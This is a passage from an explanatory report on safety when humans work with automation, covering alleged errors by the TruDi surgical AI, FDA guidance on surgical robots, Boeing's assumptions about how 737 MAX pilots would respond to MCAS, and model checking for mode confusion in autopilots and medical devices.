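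In February 2026, Reuters examined reports on one such product, the TruDi Navigation System. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to TruDi, which had been on the market for about three years. Before the change, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events.

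According to those reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most cases, TruDi allegedly gave surgeons incorrect information about where their instruments were. In one case, fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from the patient's nose, and in another the surgeon punctured the base of the skull.

Two other patients had strokes after allegedly suffering damage to a carotid artery, and both sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had her operation in June 2022, and her lawsuit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. Her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he had no idea he was near the artery, but a court order prevented Reuters from seeing them. Donna Fernihough had her operation in May 2023, and her lawsuit alleges that Acclarent knew or should have known that the AI made the system less accurate and reliable.

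Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal link between TruDi or its AI and any injury. In its view, the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. Reuters could not verify the claims in the lawsuits.

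Reports involving TruDi rose from fewer than three a year (eight in about three years) to about 25 a year (100 in about four years), roughly nine times as many. But surgeons may have used TruDi more often after 2021, and publicity and lawsuits can prompt people to report events they would previously have ignored.

It is also unclear how the AI would have caused these errors. Acclarent said its machine learning identified parts of the patient's anatomy and calculated the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon had chosen. Most of the alleged errors concerned the instrument's position, which depends on tracking and on matching the patient to the scan. The 2021 software might also have affected those functions, or the fault might lie in the tracking equipment or in how the team set it up. To find out, investigators would need the software version and system records from each operation,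 and an independent check of the instrument's actual position.

So the evidence is strong enough to justify an investigation, but not to blame the AI or to clear it.

### Recalls of AI devices

Recalls are firmer evidence of a problem than unconfirmed reports, because in a recall a company has to correct a device or remove it from use. Reuters also reported that researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale had linked 60 FDA-authorised AI devices to 182 recalls, in a research letter published in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

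Early recalls suggest that some problems appear only when hospitals start using a device, and that testing before authorisation could catch more of them. But AI did not necessarily cause all 182 recalls, because a company may also recall a device that contains AI for a fault in its ordinary software, hardware or instructions. The 60 devices averaged about three recalls each, so a few products could also account for much of the total.

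### What the FDA is asking of surgical robots

In September 2026 the FDA released 50 pages of draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit when they seek approval for a surgical robot. Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026) says this appears to be the agency's first formal guidance on the subject, more than 30 years after surgeons first used a robot in the United States. Kelly's *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (2026) says the draft covers the main parts of the control loop, including delays, control of instrument movement and position, and the surgeon's view. The draft also covers labelling and user training.

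Manufacturers also have more general guidance on human factors testing, in which typical users try a device under realistic conditions. The final version, which FDA (2026) published in May, bases the human factors information a company must submit on the device's risks. A risk-based approach suits surgical robots if the assessment includes rare events. A surgeon who does well in a routine test may still be unprepared for a non-recoverable error during an operation. The airline pilots in the experiments by Casner and colleagues had the same difficulty with unexpected emergencies.

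The draft applies to robots under a practitioner's direct control or supervision, with the console in the same operating room as the patient. It excludes autonomous robots and those a surgeon operates from another room or city, although the FDA says some of its recommendations may be relevant to them.

Handover is hardest in remote and autonomous surgery, which the draft leaves out. If a remote surgeon's connection fails, someone beside the patient must be able to take over, because the surgeon isn't there to convert to open surgery. If a robot carries out part of an operation by itself, the surgeon supervises it instead of controlling it, and may have lost track of the operation by the time the robot stops. Medmarc reports that a US government research agency will spend up to $175.3 million over five years on projects that include autonomous robots for treating strokes.

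The FDA scheduled a public workshop for 2 and 3 December 2026 on medical robots that can act autonomously or be operated remotely. The FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) gives the workshop's aims as learning more about users' experience and supporting the evaluation of benefits and risks. Medmarc lists terminology, technical considerations and future policy among the topics.

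In March, the Society of Robotic Surgery (SRS, 2026) planned a panel with regulators on remote surgery. The agenda covered how to handle delays, lost connections and "fail-safe transition", meaning how the system reaches a safe state after a failure. It also included talks on training and on what rural hospitals would need before agreeing to remote surgery. A rural hospital that wants remote surgery because it has no suitable specialist may also have nobody who can finish the operation if the connection fails.

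Industry and patient groups asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its draft guidance and align the draft with the agency's other guidance, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. They also asked about animal testing and evaluation by simulation. Consistent rules would make submissions easier to prepare, but limiting the cybersecurity requirements could be risky for any robot that depends on a network, because an attack that cuts the connection would force the same handover as an ordinary fault.

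## The human response assumed in safety assessments

Before an airliner carries passengers, its manufacturer must show that each foreseeable failure will be either rare enough or mild enough. How mild a failure is often depends on what the pilots do about it, so the manufacturer must also predict their response. This prediction covers what pilots will notice, how soon they will act and whether they will do the right thing, so it is in effect a model of the human, though engineers seldom call it that. The prediction for the Boeing 737 MAX was wrong, and investigators later examined it in unusual detail.

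### How a severity rating depends on the crew

A functional hazard assessment lists the ways a system could fail, including by acting when it should not, and rates how severe the effects of each failure would be. The rating determines how rare the failure must be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the agency's current guidance on these assessments, sorts failures that affect safety into four severity classes.

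| Class | Effect on the crew | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly more work, or conditions that make the crew less efficient | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | So much work or distress that nobody can rely on the crew to do their tasks accurately or completely | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Death or incapacitation, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

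Whether a failure is rated "major" or "hazardous" depends largely on a judgement about how people will respond, and the choice changes the target probability by a factor of 100. A "catastrophic" rating also adds a rule that no single failure, however unlikely, may cause the outcome. The original MCAS, which one faulty sensor could trigger, would have broken this rule if Boeing had rated a false activation as catastrophic.

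In safety assessments for the FAA, specialists judge whether the crew will recognise the problem and whether the workload is excessive. If they are satisfied on both points, the manufacturer may assume that the crew takes the corrective action, which in effect sets the crew's chance of failing to zero. The FAA does not ask manufacturers to estimate that chance because it considers such estimates unfeasible at present. The 1988 guidance, which applied when Boeing certified the MAX, also let manufacturers assume a correct response. One condition was that they had designed the controls and warnings to minimise crew errors.

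### What Boeing assumed about MCAS

Boeing told the NTSB that its assessment of MCAS used four assumptions, which it applied to flight controls on all its models:

- Pilots readily recognise an unwanted input and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
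- Pilots follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.

These assumptions were consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance. The one about re-trimming came from the agency's own guide to flight testing.

Boeing used an engineering simulator to rate the hazard of a false MCAS activation. Its engineers made the stabilizer move as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and could feel the column getting heavier. Boeing concluded that pilots would readily recognise these signs and could return to level flight with the column or the trim. It also concluded that they would recognise continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabilizer and follow the procedure for it. On that basis it rated the hazard as "major". After Boeing decided in March 2016 to extend MCAS to lower speeds, pilots evaluated the hazard again in a simulator, and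 the rating stayed the same.

Boeing explained that it was testing pilots' response to the stabilizer's movement, whatever the cause. This saves effort, since several faults can move a stabilizer. But the simulator test left out the other effects of a faulty sensor, such as the stick shaker and the warnings about airspeed and altitude, so pilots did not have to work out which problem to deal with first. The Lion Air crew who landed safely went through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabilizer.

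Including the missing alarms in Boeing's test could have changed the failure's rating, because workload is part of what separates a major failure from a hazardous one. The test supported the claim that pilots can counter a moving stabilizer when they have little else to deal with, but it was poor evidence of how much work a faulty sensor would give them.

Boeing's conclusion about "continuous" trim was also weak because MCAS trimmed in bursts, and pilots who expected a runaway stabilizer to keep moving might not recognise one that paused. Re-trimming, the response Boeing had assumed, reset MCAS and allowed it to activate again.

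The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the accident crews had not acted in line with the re-trimming assumption. This is fair of the Ethiopian captain, but it fits Lion Air 610 less well. For most of that flight the crew re-trimmed as Boeing had assumed, but they did not go on to the memorised procedure that would have stopped the trim.

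### Four seconds to respond

Boeing also needed to estimate how far the stabilizer would move before a pilot reacted. FAA guidance tells test pilots to wait before correcting a simulated malfunction, often allowing one second to recognise it and three more to react. The delay is meant to make up for the fact that test pilots know what is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seemed to have turned it into a design assumption that airline pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. For MCAS, the sum was:

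0.27 degrees per second × 4 seconds = 1.08 degrees

If a pilot began to correct the trim four seconds after it started moving, as assumed, they should have had little trouble overcoming the error. On the Ethiopian flight, the captain began to correct it after about 12 seconds. The automation's first trim input lasted nine or ten seconds on all three flights, so the crews faced an initial error of about 2.5 degrees, more than twice what the four-second assumption allowed for.

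The review team found no studies to support the FAA's figures. The three-second reaction time dates to at least 1968, in guidance written when crews watched their autopilots constantly. The guidance required manufacturers to justify their assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so they had little reason to ask whether one second was enough.

The research the team did find suggested that pilots often need longer. In FAA studies, pilots of small aircraft took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. The team also cited an experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams, in which airline pilots took much longer than the guidance times even when they expected the emergency.

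### How the accident rate depends on recovery

A short calculation shows how much can depend on the crew:

accident rate = failure rate × probability that the crew does not recover

Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, the highest rate a "major" rating allows, and destroys the aircraft unless the crew responds correctly. A fleet that flies a million hours a year would have ten such failures a year.

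| Crews that do not recover | Accidents per flight hour | Accidents in this fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion | One in 1,000 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million | One in 100 years |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | One in 10 years |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in a million | One a year |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 200,000 | Five a year |

To meet the target for catastrophic failures, 9,999 of every 10,000 crews would have to recover. No manufacturer could demonstrate this in a simulator, because 95% confidence would require about 30,000 crews to recover without a single failure. The three MAX flights can't be used to estimate the recovery rate reliably either, because there are too few of them and two involved the same aircraft and the same faulty sensor.

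The formula is correct only if the second number describes crews who are facing that failure along with everything else it causes. In a hypothetical assessment, an engineer finds that 1 crew in 1,000 does not recover from unwanted trim alone. With several other alarms sounding, 1 crew in 5 does not recover. The engineer assumes that the alarms are unrelated to the trim fault and would coincide with it only once in 10,000 cases. The average probability of not recovering is then:

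(0.9999 × 0.001) + (0.0001 × 0.2) = about 0.00102

On this assumption, the alarms hardly matter. But if one faulty sensor causes both the trim and the alarms, they always occur together, and the probability is 0.2, nearly 200 times higher. The fleet in the table would have two accidents a year instead of about one a century.

The FAA counts a set of equipment failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Boeing's assessment needed to apply the same reasoning to the crew, because the sensor that triggered MCAS also made it harder for the pilots to respond.

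Boeing used another questionable multiplication to assess an MCAS failure that it had rated "hazardous", which had to be no more likely than 1 in 10 million. It multiplied the system's failure rate by a 1-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly. With that factor, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would be low enough. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the 1-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for calculating whether a system was safe enough.

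The FAA had to make its own risk estimate after the Lion Air crash. Its December 2018 assessment led the agency to let the MAX keep flying, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. A National Academies of Sciences panel later called for a substantial overhaul of the FAA's method, although the agency had declined to discuss the MAX assessment with the panel.

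### Estimating the probability of human error

The nuclear industry has spent decades trying to estimate how often operators will make mistakes, a field called human reliability analysis. One of the simpler methods is HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which the British ergonomist Jeremy Williams developed in the 1980s. The analyst starts with a list of general types of task, each with a base error rate, and chooses the closest match. The analyst then identifies conditions that make errors more likely. Each has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges what proportion of the maximum effect applies, from 0 to 1. The adjusting factor for each condition is:

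(maximum multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1

Suppose a crew has to stop unwanted trim by following a procedure. HEART's base error rate for changing a system's state by following procedures, with some checking, is 0.003. The maximum multipliers below also come from HEART, but the proportions are invented for illustration.

| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Proportion that applies | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
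| Unfamiliar situation | 17 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Too little time | 11 | 0.4 | 5 |
| Too much information at once | 6 | 0.6 | 4 |

The result is 0.003 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 0.3, so the crew would fail about three times in ten. If another analyst put the proportions at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, the factors would be 1.8, 2 and 2, and the result would be about 0.022. The first estimate is about 14 times the second, even though the analysts agree on the task and what makes it difficult.

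The International HRA Empirical Study tested predictions from a range of human reliability analysis methods. Fourteen crews of licensed nuclear operators dealt with emergencies in the Halden control-room simulator in Norway, and teams of analysts predicted the results without seeing them. In one emergency, reactor cooling water leaked into a steam generator. Thirteen of the 14 crews isolated the damaged generator within the time allowed, but only seven did when a second fault hid the usual signs of the leak.

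The analysts were better at predicting which tasks would be harder than at predicting how often crews would fail. Teams' estimates for the same task often differed by a factor of ten or more, and several were too optimistic about the hardest tasks. In a later American study, teams using the same method also produced different estimates, so the methods were not the only source of disagreement.

In the Halden study, crews had five minutes to shut a backup valve because a relief valve had not closed fully. All seven crews whose indicator wrongly showed the relief valve as closed missed the limit, while all seven that saw it was open met it. A single error rate for shutting a valve, regardless of what the display showed, could not have predicted both results.

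Fourteen crews are too few to check small probabilities. Even if none of them fails at a task, the true failure rate could be as high as 19%, at the usual 95% confidence level. So the study can show that an estimated failure rate for a hard task is far too low, but it can't confirm that crews fail only once in 1,000 attempts at an easy one.

These results give the FAA good reason to distrust precise figures for crew error, but they don't justify assuming that the crew will succeed. An analyst using HEART would at least have had to consider whether the pilots would be short of time or overloaded with information. Boeing's simulator test left out the alarms that could have overloaded them.

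A joint FAA-industry study from 2002, cited by the NTSB, found no method for estimating the probability of human error in operating a particular design and described the existing qualitative methods as not "very satisfactory". By 2019 the NTSB thought better methods probably existed, but certification still did not routinely use them.

### The NTSB's seven recommendations

In September 2019 the NTSB (2019) asked the FAA to:

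1. Require Boeing to consider every possible alert and indication wherever its 737 MAX assessments assumed an immediate, correct response, and to improve the design, procedures or training where needed.
2. Require manufacturers to do the same for all other airliners with US type certificates.
3. Tell foreign regulators about the recommendation on other airliners, and encourage them to act on it.
4. Develop tools and methods for checking assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to serious failures.
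5. Write those methods into its rules and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions that the guidance allows.
6. Develop design standards for systems that show pilots more clearly what has failed and what to deal with first.
7. Require airliners to have such systems.

Clearer diagnostic systems would make the right response easier for pilots to find, even if manufacturers kept predicting pilots' responses badly. The NTSB compared the MAX crews' difficulty with that of the crew of Air France 447.

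### How the assumptions got through certification

The Joint Authorities Technical Review also examined why nobody had caught the problem earlier. Boeing did not identify MCAS as subject to the FAA's rule on equipment used by the crew, and nobody designed human factors tests for it. The certification of a modified aircraft concentrates on the changes and whatever they affect. The MAX had the same angle-of-attack sensing system as the previous 737. MCAS depended on that system but did not alter it, so the certification review could miss the most important connection.

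The FAA had also delegated much of the work to a group of about 1,500 people within Boeing. The FAA office overseeing that group had 45 people, 24 of them engineers. The FAA received the hazard assessment too late to influence the design of MCAS, and only as a summary without the detailed assumptions. Boeing had not consistently updated its safety documents as MCAS changed.

The review team believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It might have, particularly if FAA engineers had questioned the use of a single sensor. But the agency's own guidance allowed the assumptions about pilots, so the FAA might still have accepted them even with closer supervision.

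### The case for standard assumptions

Standard assumptions have practical advantages. A manufacturer has to assess many failures, and testing each one on pilots who did not expect it would be very hard. A pilot who has taken part in one test is also harder to surprise in the next. A standard response time makes assessments easier to compare and keeps a manufacturer from choosing whatever figure suits its design.

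The Joint Authorities Technical Review acknowledged that the existing standards had served the industry well for decades. Airliners worldwide had averaged about one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights over the previous five years. This record is good evidence that certification as a whole works well, but little evidence that the assumed four-second response is realistic, because most failures are rare or easy to handle.

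A General Aviation Manufacturers Association working group accepted in *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023) that manufacturers could keep using standard response times, but wanted them to validate the times with representative pilots in realistic conditions, taking surprise into account. The group also recommended testing a failure both alone and in combination with other cockpit systems, with more effort for tasks that are critical, new or complex.

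A standard response time may be good enough for a simple failure with one clear warning. But a false angle-of-attack reading needs to be tested with airline crews and all the resulting alarms, because the standard time was never based on situations like that.

### What has changed since

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in 2020, requires the FAA to review and update its requirements and guidance on human factors in the cockpit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. The act also requires the FAA to make manufacturers consider realistic pilot response times when they assess significant changes to an existing airliner. Manufacturers' evaluations must include airline pilots with varying levels of experience.

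A stricter provision bars the FAA from certifying a new or modified airliner unless the manufacturer has based its assumed response times on tests, analysis or another technical method. According to the text GAMA quotes, the provision takes effect only after the FAA completes an expert review and issues regulations.

*System Safety Assessments* (2024), an FAA rule that took effect that September, made the requirements for safety assessments more consistent across an aircraft's systems. Much of the rule deals with latent failures, which stay hidden until another failure combines with them. The FAA listed four earlier NTSB recommendations that the rule addresses, but none of the seven that the NTSB issued in 2019. One of the four, from 2014, asked the FAA to make sure that manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions in their assessments of new technology.

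The guidance accompanying the rule goes further on pilots. If a design depends on the crew, the FAA now expects the manufacturer to verify that the aircraft provides the necessary indications, that the crew will recognise them, and that the crew can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. Manufacturers should consult pilots and human factors specialists, and may need simulator or flight tests in complex situations. They should also consider what happens if the crew does not respond as expected, and whether to change the task or the system.

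Boeing would have been much more likely to notice the missing alarms if it had followed this guidance carefully. But the guidance is voluntary, because a manufacturer can propose another way to comply. It also still allows the manufacturer to count a human response as successful once specialists are satisfied.

Work on better methods continues. In FAA-sponsored research, the Volpe Center, a US Transportation Department research centre, analysed operational data on how crews respond. In December 2024 GAMA, the manufacturers' association, submitted its *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) to the FAA and three other regulators. Both efforts address the NTSB's request for better tools, but neither by itself obliges a manufacturer to validate its assumptions.

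The 2024 rule and guidance therefore meet only part of what the NTSB asked for in 2019, and they do not establish whether the NTSB considers any of its seven recommendations fulfilled. The FAA went further with the MAX. Under its conditions for returning the aircraft to service, safety after a stabilizer failure could no longer depend on the crew responding quickly.

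## Formal models that search for mode confusion

A simulator test like Boeing's covers only the situations someone thinks to try. A computer can search far more of them, given exact descriptions of the machine and of what the operator believes about it. A program runs both descriptions through the same events and looks for any sequence after which the operator's prediction is wrong. Engineers call this model checking and use it routinely on computer hardware and communication protocols.

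### Two state machines

A state machine consists of a list of states, a starting state, a list of events, and rules that give the next state after each event. A change from one state to another is called a transition. For example, pressing a thermostat's hold button causes a transition between its "schedule" and "hold" states.

To compare a machine with an operator's mental model, an analyst writes both as state machines and joins them. Each state of the combined machine is a pair (m, u), where m is the state of the real machine and u is the state the operator has in mind. An event e acts on both parts at once:

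(m, u) → (machine's next state after e, operator's next expected state after e)

The machine's rules come from its design, and the operator's rules describe what the operator thinks each event does. If the operator doesn't know that an event exists, then u, the state the operator thinks the machine is in, stays the same when that event happens.

The analyst then writes a property that should hold in every pair, such as "the expected thrust equals the actual thrust". The program starts from the first pair, tries every event and lists any new pairs that result. It does the same for each new pair until no more appear. The finished list contains every reachable pair, and the search always ends if the number of possible pairs is finite. If a pair breaks the property, the program prints the sequence of events that led to it, called an error trace.

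### The 737-300 autothrottle, worked by hand

The takeoff autothrottle that Sarter and Woods asked pilots about is simple enough to check by hand. Below 64 knots, its N1 mode moves the thrust levers to takeoff thrust, and at 64 knots and above, its hold mode leaves them where the pilot puts them.

A simple model needs three facts, each with two possible values: the mode (N1 or hold), the actual thrust (high or low), and the thrust the operator expects (high or low). That gives eight possible combined states. In this operator's mental model, pulling the levers back always reduces thrust, which then stays low. The mental model leaves out disconnecting the autothrottle, a step that 16 of the 20 pilots in the experiment also left out at first.

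Three events can occur:

- **The pilot pulls the levers back.** Actual and expected thrust both become low.
- **The autothrottle advances the levers.** This happens only in N1 mode. Actual thrust becomes high, but expected thrust doesn't change, because the operator doesn't know about this event.
- **The aircraft reaches 64 knots.** The mode changes from N1 to hold, and nothing else changes.

| State | Mode | Actual thrust | Expected thrust | What can happen next |
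|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | N1 | High | High | Pilot pulls back: B. 64 knots: D |
| B | N1 | Low | Low | Levers advance: C. 64 knots: E |
| C | N1 | High | **Low** | Pilot pulls back: B. 64 knots: F |
| D | Hold | High | High | Pilot pulls back: E |
| E | Hold | Low | Low | No further change |
| F | Hold | High | **Low** | Pilot pulls back: E |

Six of the eight states are reachable. The other two, in which thrust is low but the pilot expects it to be high, never occur because only the pilot reduces thrust. The pilot's prediction is wrong in states C and F. In the shortest error trace, which has two steps, the pilot pulls the levers back and the autothrottle advances them again.

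In F, the aircraft has accelerated through 64 knots with the levers forward, and the autothrottle now leaves them there. Pulling them back again would work, but the pilot has no reason to do so until noticing the thrust.

One way to repair this is to change the machine so that pulling the levers back also disconnects the autothrottle. Only three states would then be reachable: N1 with high thrust, hold with high thrust, and disconnected with low thrust. Expected and actual thrust would match in all three.

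But the result depends on the property checked. If the model also records whether the operator thinks the autothrottle is on, the disconnected state fails the check, because the operator has switched it off without knowing. This wouldn't matter in an aborted takeoff, but it could matter to a pilot who had only meant to reduce thrust for a moment and expected the autothrottle to restore it. The pilot flying Asiana 214 similarly switched off his speed control by moving the thrust levers.

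The alternative is to leave the machine unchanged and improve the operator's mental model. An operator who knows both rules, and always knows which mode is active, expects the levers to advance in N1 mode, so states C and F disappear. But thrust still returns after every pull below 64 knots, as the operator now expects, so the takeoff still isn't aborted.

A cruder rule, always disconnecting the autothrottle before pulling the levers back, works better. Expected and actual thrust then match in all four reachable states, thrust stays low, and the pilot doesn't need to know the mode or the speed. The pilot in the experiment who thought disconnecting was just standard procedure would still have stopped the aircraft. A mental model can therefore be good enough for a task without explaining much, although this one fails if the pilot forgets to disconnect the autothrottle.

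### An autopilot that climbed through its altitude

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) applies the method to an event from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. One crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed altitude capture, the function that makes the autopilot level off.

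Just above 4,000 feet, the autopilot automatically switched to a mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly, and the switch disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second later the captain adjusted the vertical speed. This took the autopilot out of the levelling mode, and nothing limited the climb. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute, the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

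Rushby described the autopilot with two variables: its vertical mode, which had four possible values, and whether capture was armed. The pilot's mental model needed only one variable, whether capture was on. In this model, once the pilot turns capture on, it stays on until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot turns it off. The program checked that the pilot believes capture is on exactly when the autopilot has it armed or is already levelling off. It took 0.24 seconds to find the captain's error, which was to select vertical speed after arming capture and getting close to the altitude.

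The search was more useful when Rushby tested repairs. Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer, who had studied the same event, proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft was holding its altitude. With that change, the program found another mismatch, in which pressing the altitude-hold button now disarmed capture in the autopilot but not in the mental model.

Rushby undid that part of the change, and a third mismatch appeared. A pilot who pressed the capture button again during the level-off would think capture was off while the aircraft continued to level off. Rushby then made the autopilot ignore the button at that stage, and the program found no more errors in the seven remaining states.

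That last result is weaker than it looks because Rushby's change removed the button press from the mental model as well as from the autopilot. A pilot who pressed the button without knowing that the autopilot would ignore it would still be wrong.

He also modeled a forgetful pilot, whose belief about capture could flip at any moment, and added a light that showed whether capture was armed. If the pilot checked the light before every action, no action led to a surprise. But the model treats looking and acting as one step. In the simulator, the display stopped showing capture as armed only a tenth of a second before the captain acted. The repaired logic would have protected him whether or not he looked, because it would have kept capture armed.

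Rushby did not know how accurately his description matched the real autopilot, and offered it only as a demonstration. The description also allowed impossible sequences, such as reaching an altitude before getting near it. For properties like this one, the extra sequences can cause false alarms but can't hide a real error.

### A list of error-prone features

Leveson and her colleagues started from the design instead of the operator's beliefs. They listed six categories of design features that tend to cause mode confusion, which an analyst can look for in a specification. These categories fit accidents and incidents in this field well.

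| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | On the A320, "-33" meant 3,300 feet per minute in one mode, while similar digits meant 3.3 degrees in another |
| Inconsistent behaviour | The 777's autothrottle "woke up" at low speed in some modes but not in HOLD |
| Indirect mode change | A faulty altimeter put the Turkish Airlines autothrottle into its landing mode |
| Lack of feedback | Nothing told 737 MAX pilots that MCAS was moving the trim |
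| Limits on the operator's authority | The A300-600's trim switch did not work while the autopilot was engaged |
| Unintended side effects | Moving the 777's thrust levers switched off speed control |

Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, tried this approach on a flight management system. They based the system on the pilot's guide for the MD-11 airliner but invented many of the details, so their findings do not apply to the real aircraft.

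In one example, the system levels the aircraft off during a descent if it is going too fast as it nears an altitude with a speed limit. The aircraft resumes its descent after slowing down. A message about the speed limit appears on one display, but the mode annunciation doesn't change, so the pilot has no direct way of knowing that the system has changed mode.

They also found an inconsistency between two similar messages. "Add drag" required the pilot to extend the speedbrakes, but "Reduce drag" required no action, because the system would add thrust itself if the speed fell far enough. Finally, they compared the pilot's guide with the specification and found that the two gave different conditions for the change from cruise to early descent, so a pilot who had learned the guide perfectly could still have been wrong about when the change would happen.

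A feature list is easy to use early in a design and doesn't require guessing what a particular pilot believes. Its weakness is that many of the listed features are useful. For example, every automatic level-off is an indirect mode change, but pilots would want to keep it. An analyst can use the list to find where confusion might arise, but not to determine whether an operator would be mistaken. Rodriguez and colleagues left that judgement to human factors experts, and reported that the earlier altitude-capture study had shown the need to add a model of the operator's view.

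*Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking* (Byrnes and Sturton, 2019) examined the specification of a driving system. It found 23 transitions whose outcome the specification left uncertain because of three main ambiguities, and 52 that the interface did not communicate clearly. A driver might become confused at these transitions, but the counts do not predict how many confusions will occur.

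Leveson's group has since turned to a broader method. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts a hazard analysis that also covers organisations and safety culture. Unlike a state machine of the autothrottle, this analysis can identify causes outside the cockpit, such as the omission of the instructor's warning about HOLD from Asiana's manuals.

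### Does the pilot have enough information?

An operator can do a task with a very incomplete mental model, provided that the missing parts don't affect the task. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann turned this into a test of whether the operator can tell, from what they know and what the display shows, which of the outcomes that matter will follow. If two machine states look the same to the operator, but the same action leads to a good outcome in one and a bad outcome in the other, the operator cannot tell which outcome to expect.

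The display in the autothrottle example distinguishes N1 from hold, so the weakness is in the operator's knowledge. In the Therac-25 overdoses at Tyler, it was in the display, which showed only the settings the operator had asked for. Degani and Heymann describe an autopilot with both problems in *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction*.

Suppose an aircraft is climbing to 9,000 feet and the autopilot begins its level-off at 7,000. At 8,500 feet, a controller tells the crew to descend. If the pilot sets 8,000 feet, the aircraft descends to that altitude, but if the pilot sets 6,000 feet, it keeps climbing indefinitely. The outcome depends on whether the new altitude is above or below 7,000 feet, where the level-off began.

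A crew reported this kind of event to NASA. They were climbing through 26,500 feet to 27,000 when they received a clearance to descend to 24,000. The first officer set the new altitude, but the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute. Neither pilot noticed until a controller asked for their altitude at 28,500 feet.

According to Degani and Heymann, neither the manual nor the training mentioned the condition. But they argued that teaching it would not solve the problem. The altitude at which the level-off begins varies from climb to climb and the display doesn't record it, so a pilot would know it only by watching the altitude at the exact moment the mode changed. They concluded that the display or the autopilot itself had to change.

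They were right that pilots could not use the full rule with that display. But the autothrottle example suggests that training might still help if it taught a cautious habit instead. Pilots could select a new descent mode whenever they reset the altitude during a level-off, without working out whether it was necessary. Whether this would work depends on the rest of the autopilot's logic, which analysts could check in the same way. Even a habit that worked would be a poor substitute for an autopilot that always went to the selected altitude.

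### How rare conditions drop out of a mental model

A model checker can show that a mental model is wrong, but not why a trained pilot would hold it. Denis Javaux, a work psychology researcher at the University of Liège, and Peter Polson offered an explanation. In Rushby's summary, people unconsciously simplify what they know about a system by dropping the parts they rarely use.

With the autothrottle, this process might start when a pilot learns in training that the levers behave differently below 64 knots. On almost every flight, the aircraft accelerates through that speed without incident and the exception doesn't matter. The pilot might eventually remember only the simple rule that produced states C and F.

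If this is right, engineers can predict likely mistakes before anyone makes them. Rushby suggested taking the full set of rules from the training material, removing the conditions that pilots rarely encounter, and checking the simplified version against the machine. This would be most valuable for emergency procedures, whose conditions are almost all rare.

The results from Sarter and Woods only partly fit the theory. Three pilots had learned the exception but needed a prompt to remember it. However, the trainees, who were just finishing their course, did not do clearly better than the experienced pilots, as they should have if disuse were the main cause. Some pilots may never have learned the exception. The experiment included only six trainees, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

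Javaux (2000) worked on combining the two approaches. A paper he co-wrote proposes using automatic searches to explore autopilot designs before anyone builds them, and to check mental models based on data from real users.

### A painkiller pump, a radiotherapy machine and a wheelchair

Researchers have also used model checking on medical devices. In one project, they modelled a nurse programming a patient-controlled painkiller pump and had software generate the nurse's mistakes. They found a mistake that caused a problem, then used the model to compare several solutions. This approach can find dangerous slips, such as skipping or repeating a step, that nobody had thought of.

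The errors such a check can find also depend on how much of the world the model includes. In the morphine accident, a check of a model containing only the pump and the nurse would find no mismatch between them about the dose. The error appears only if the model also includes the real concentration of the drug in the cassette.

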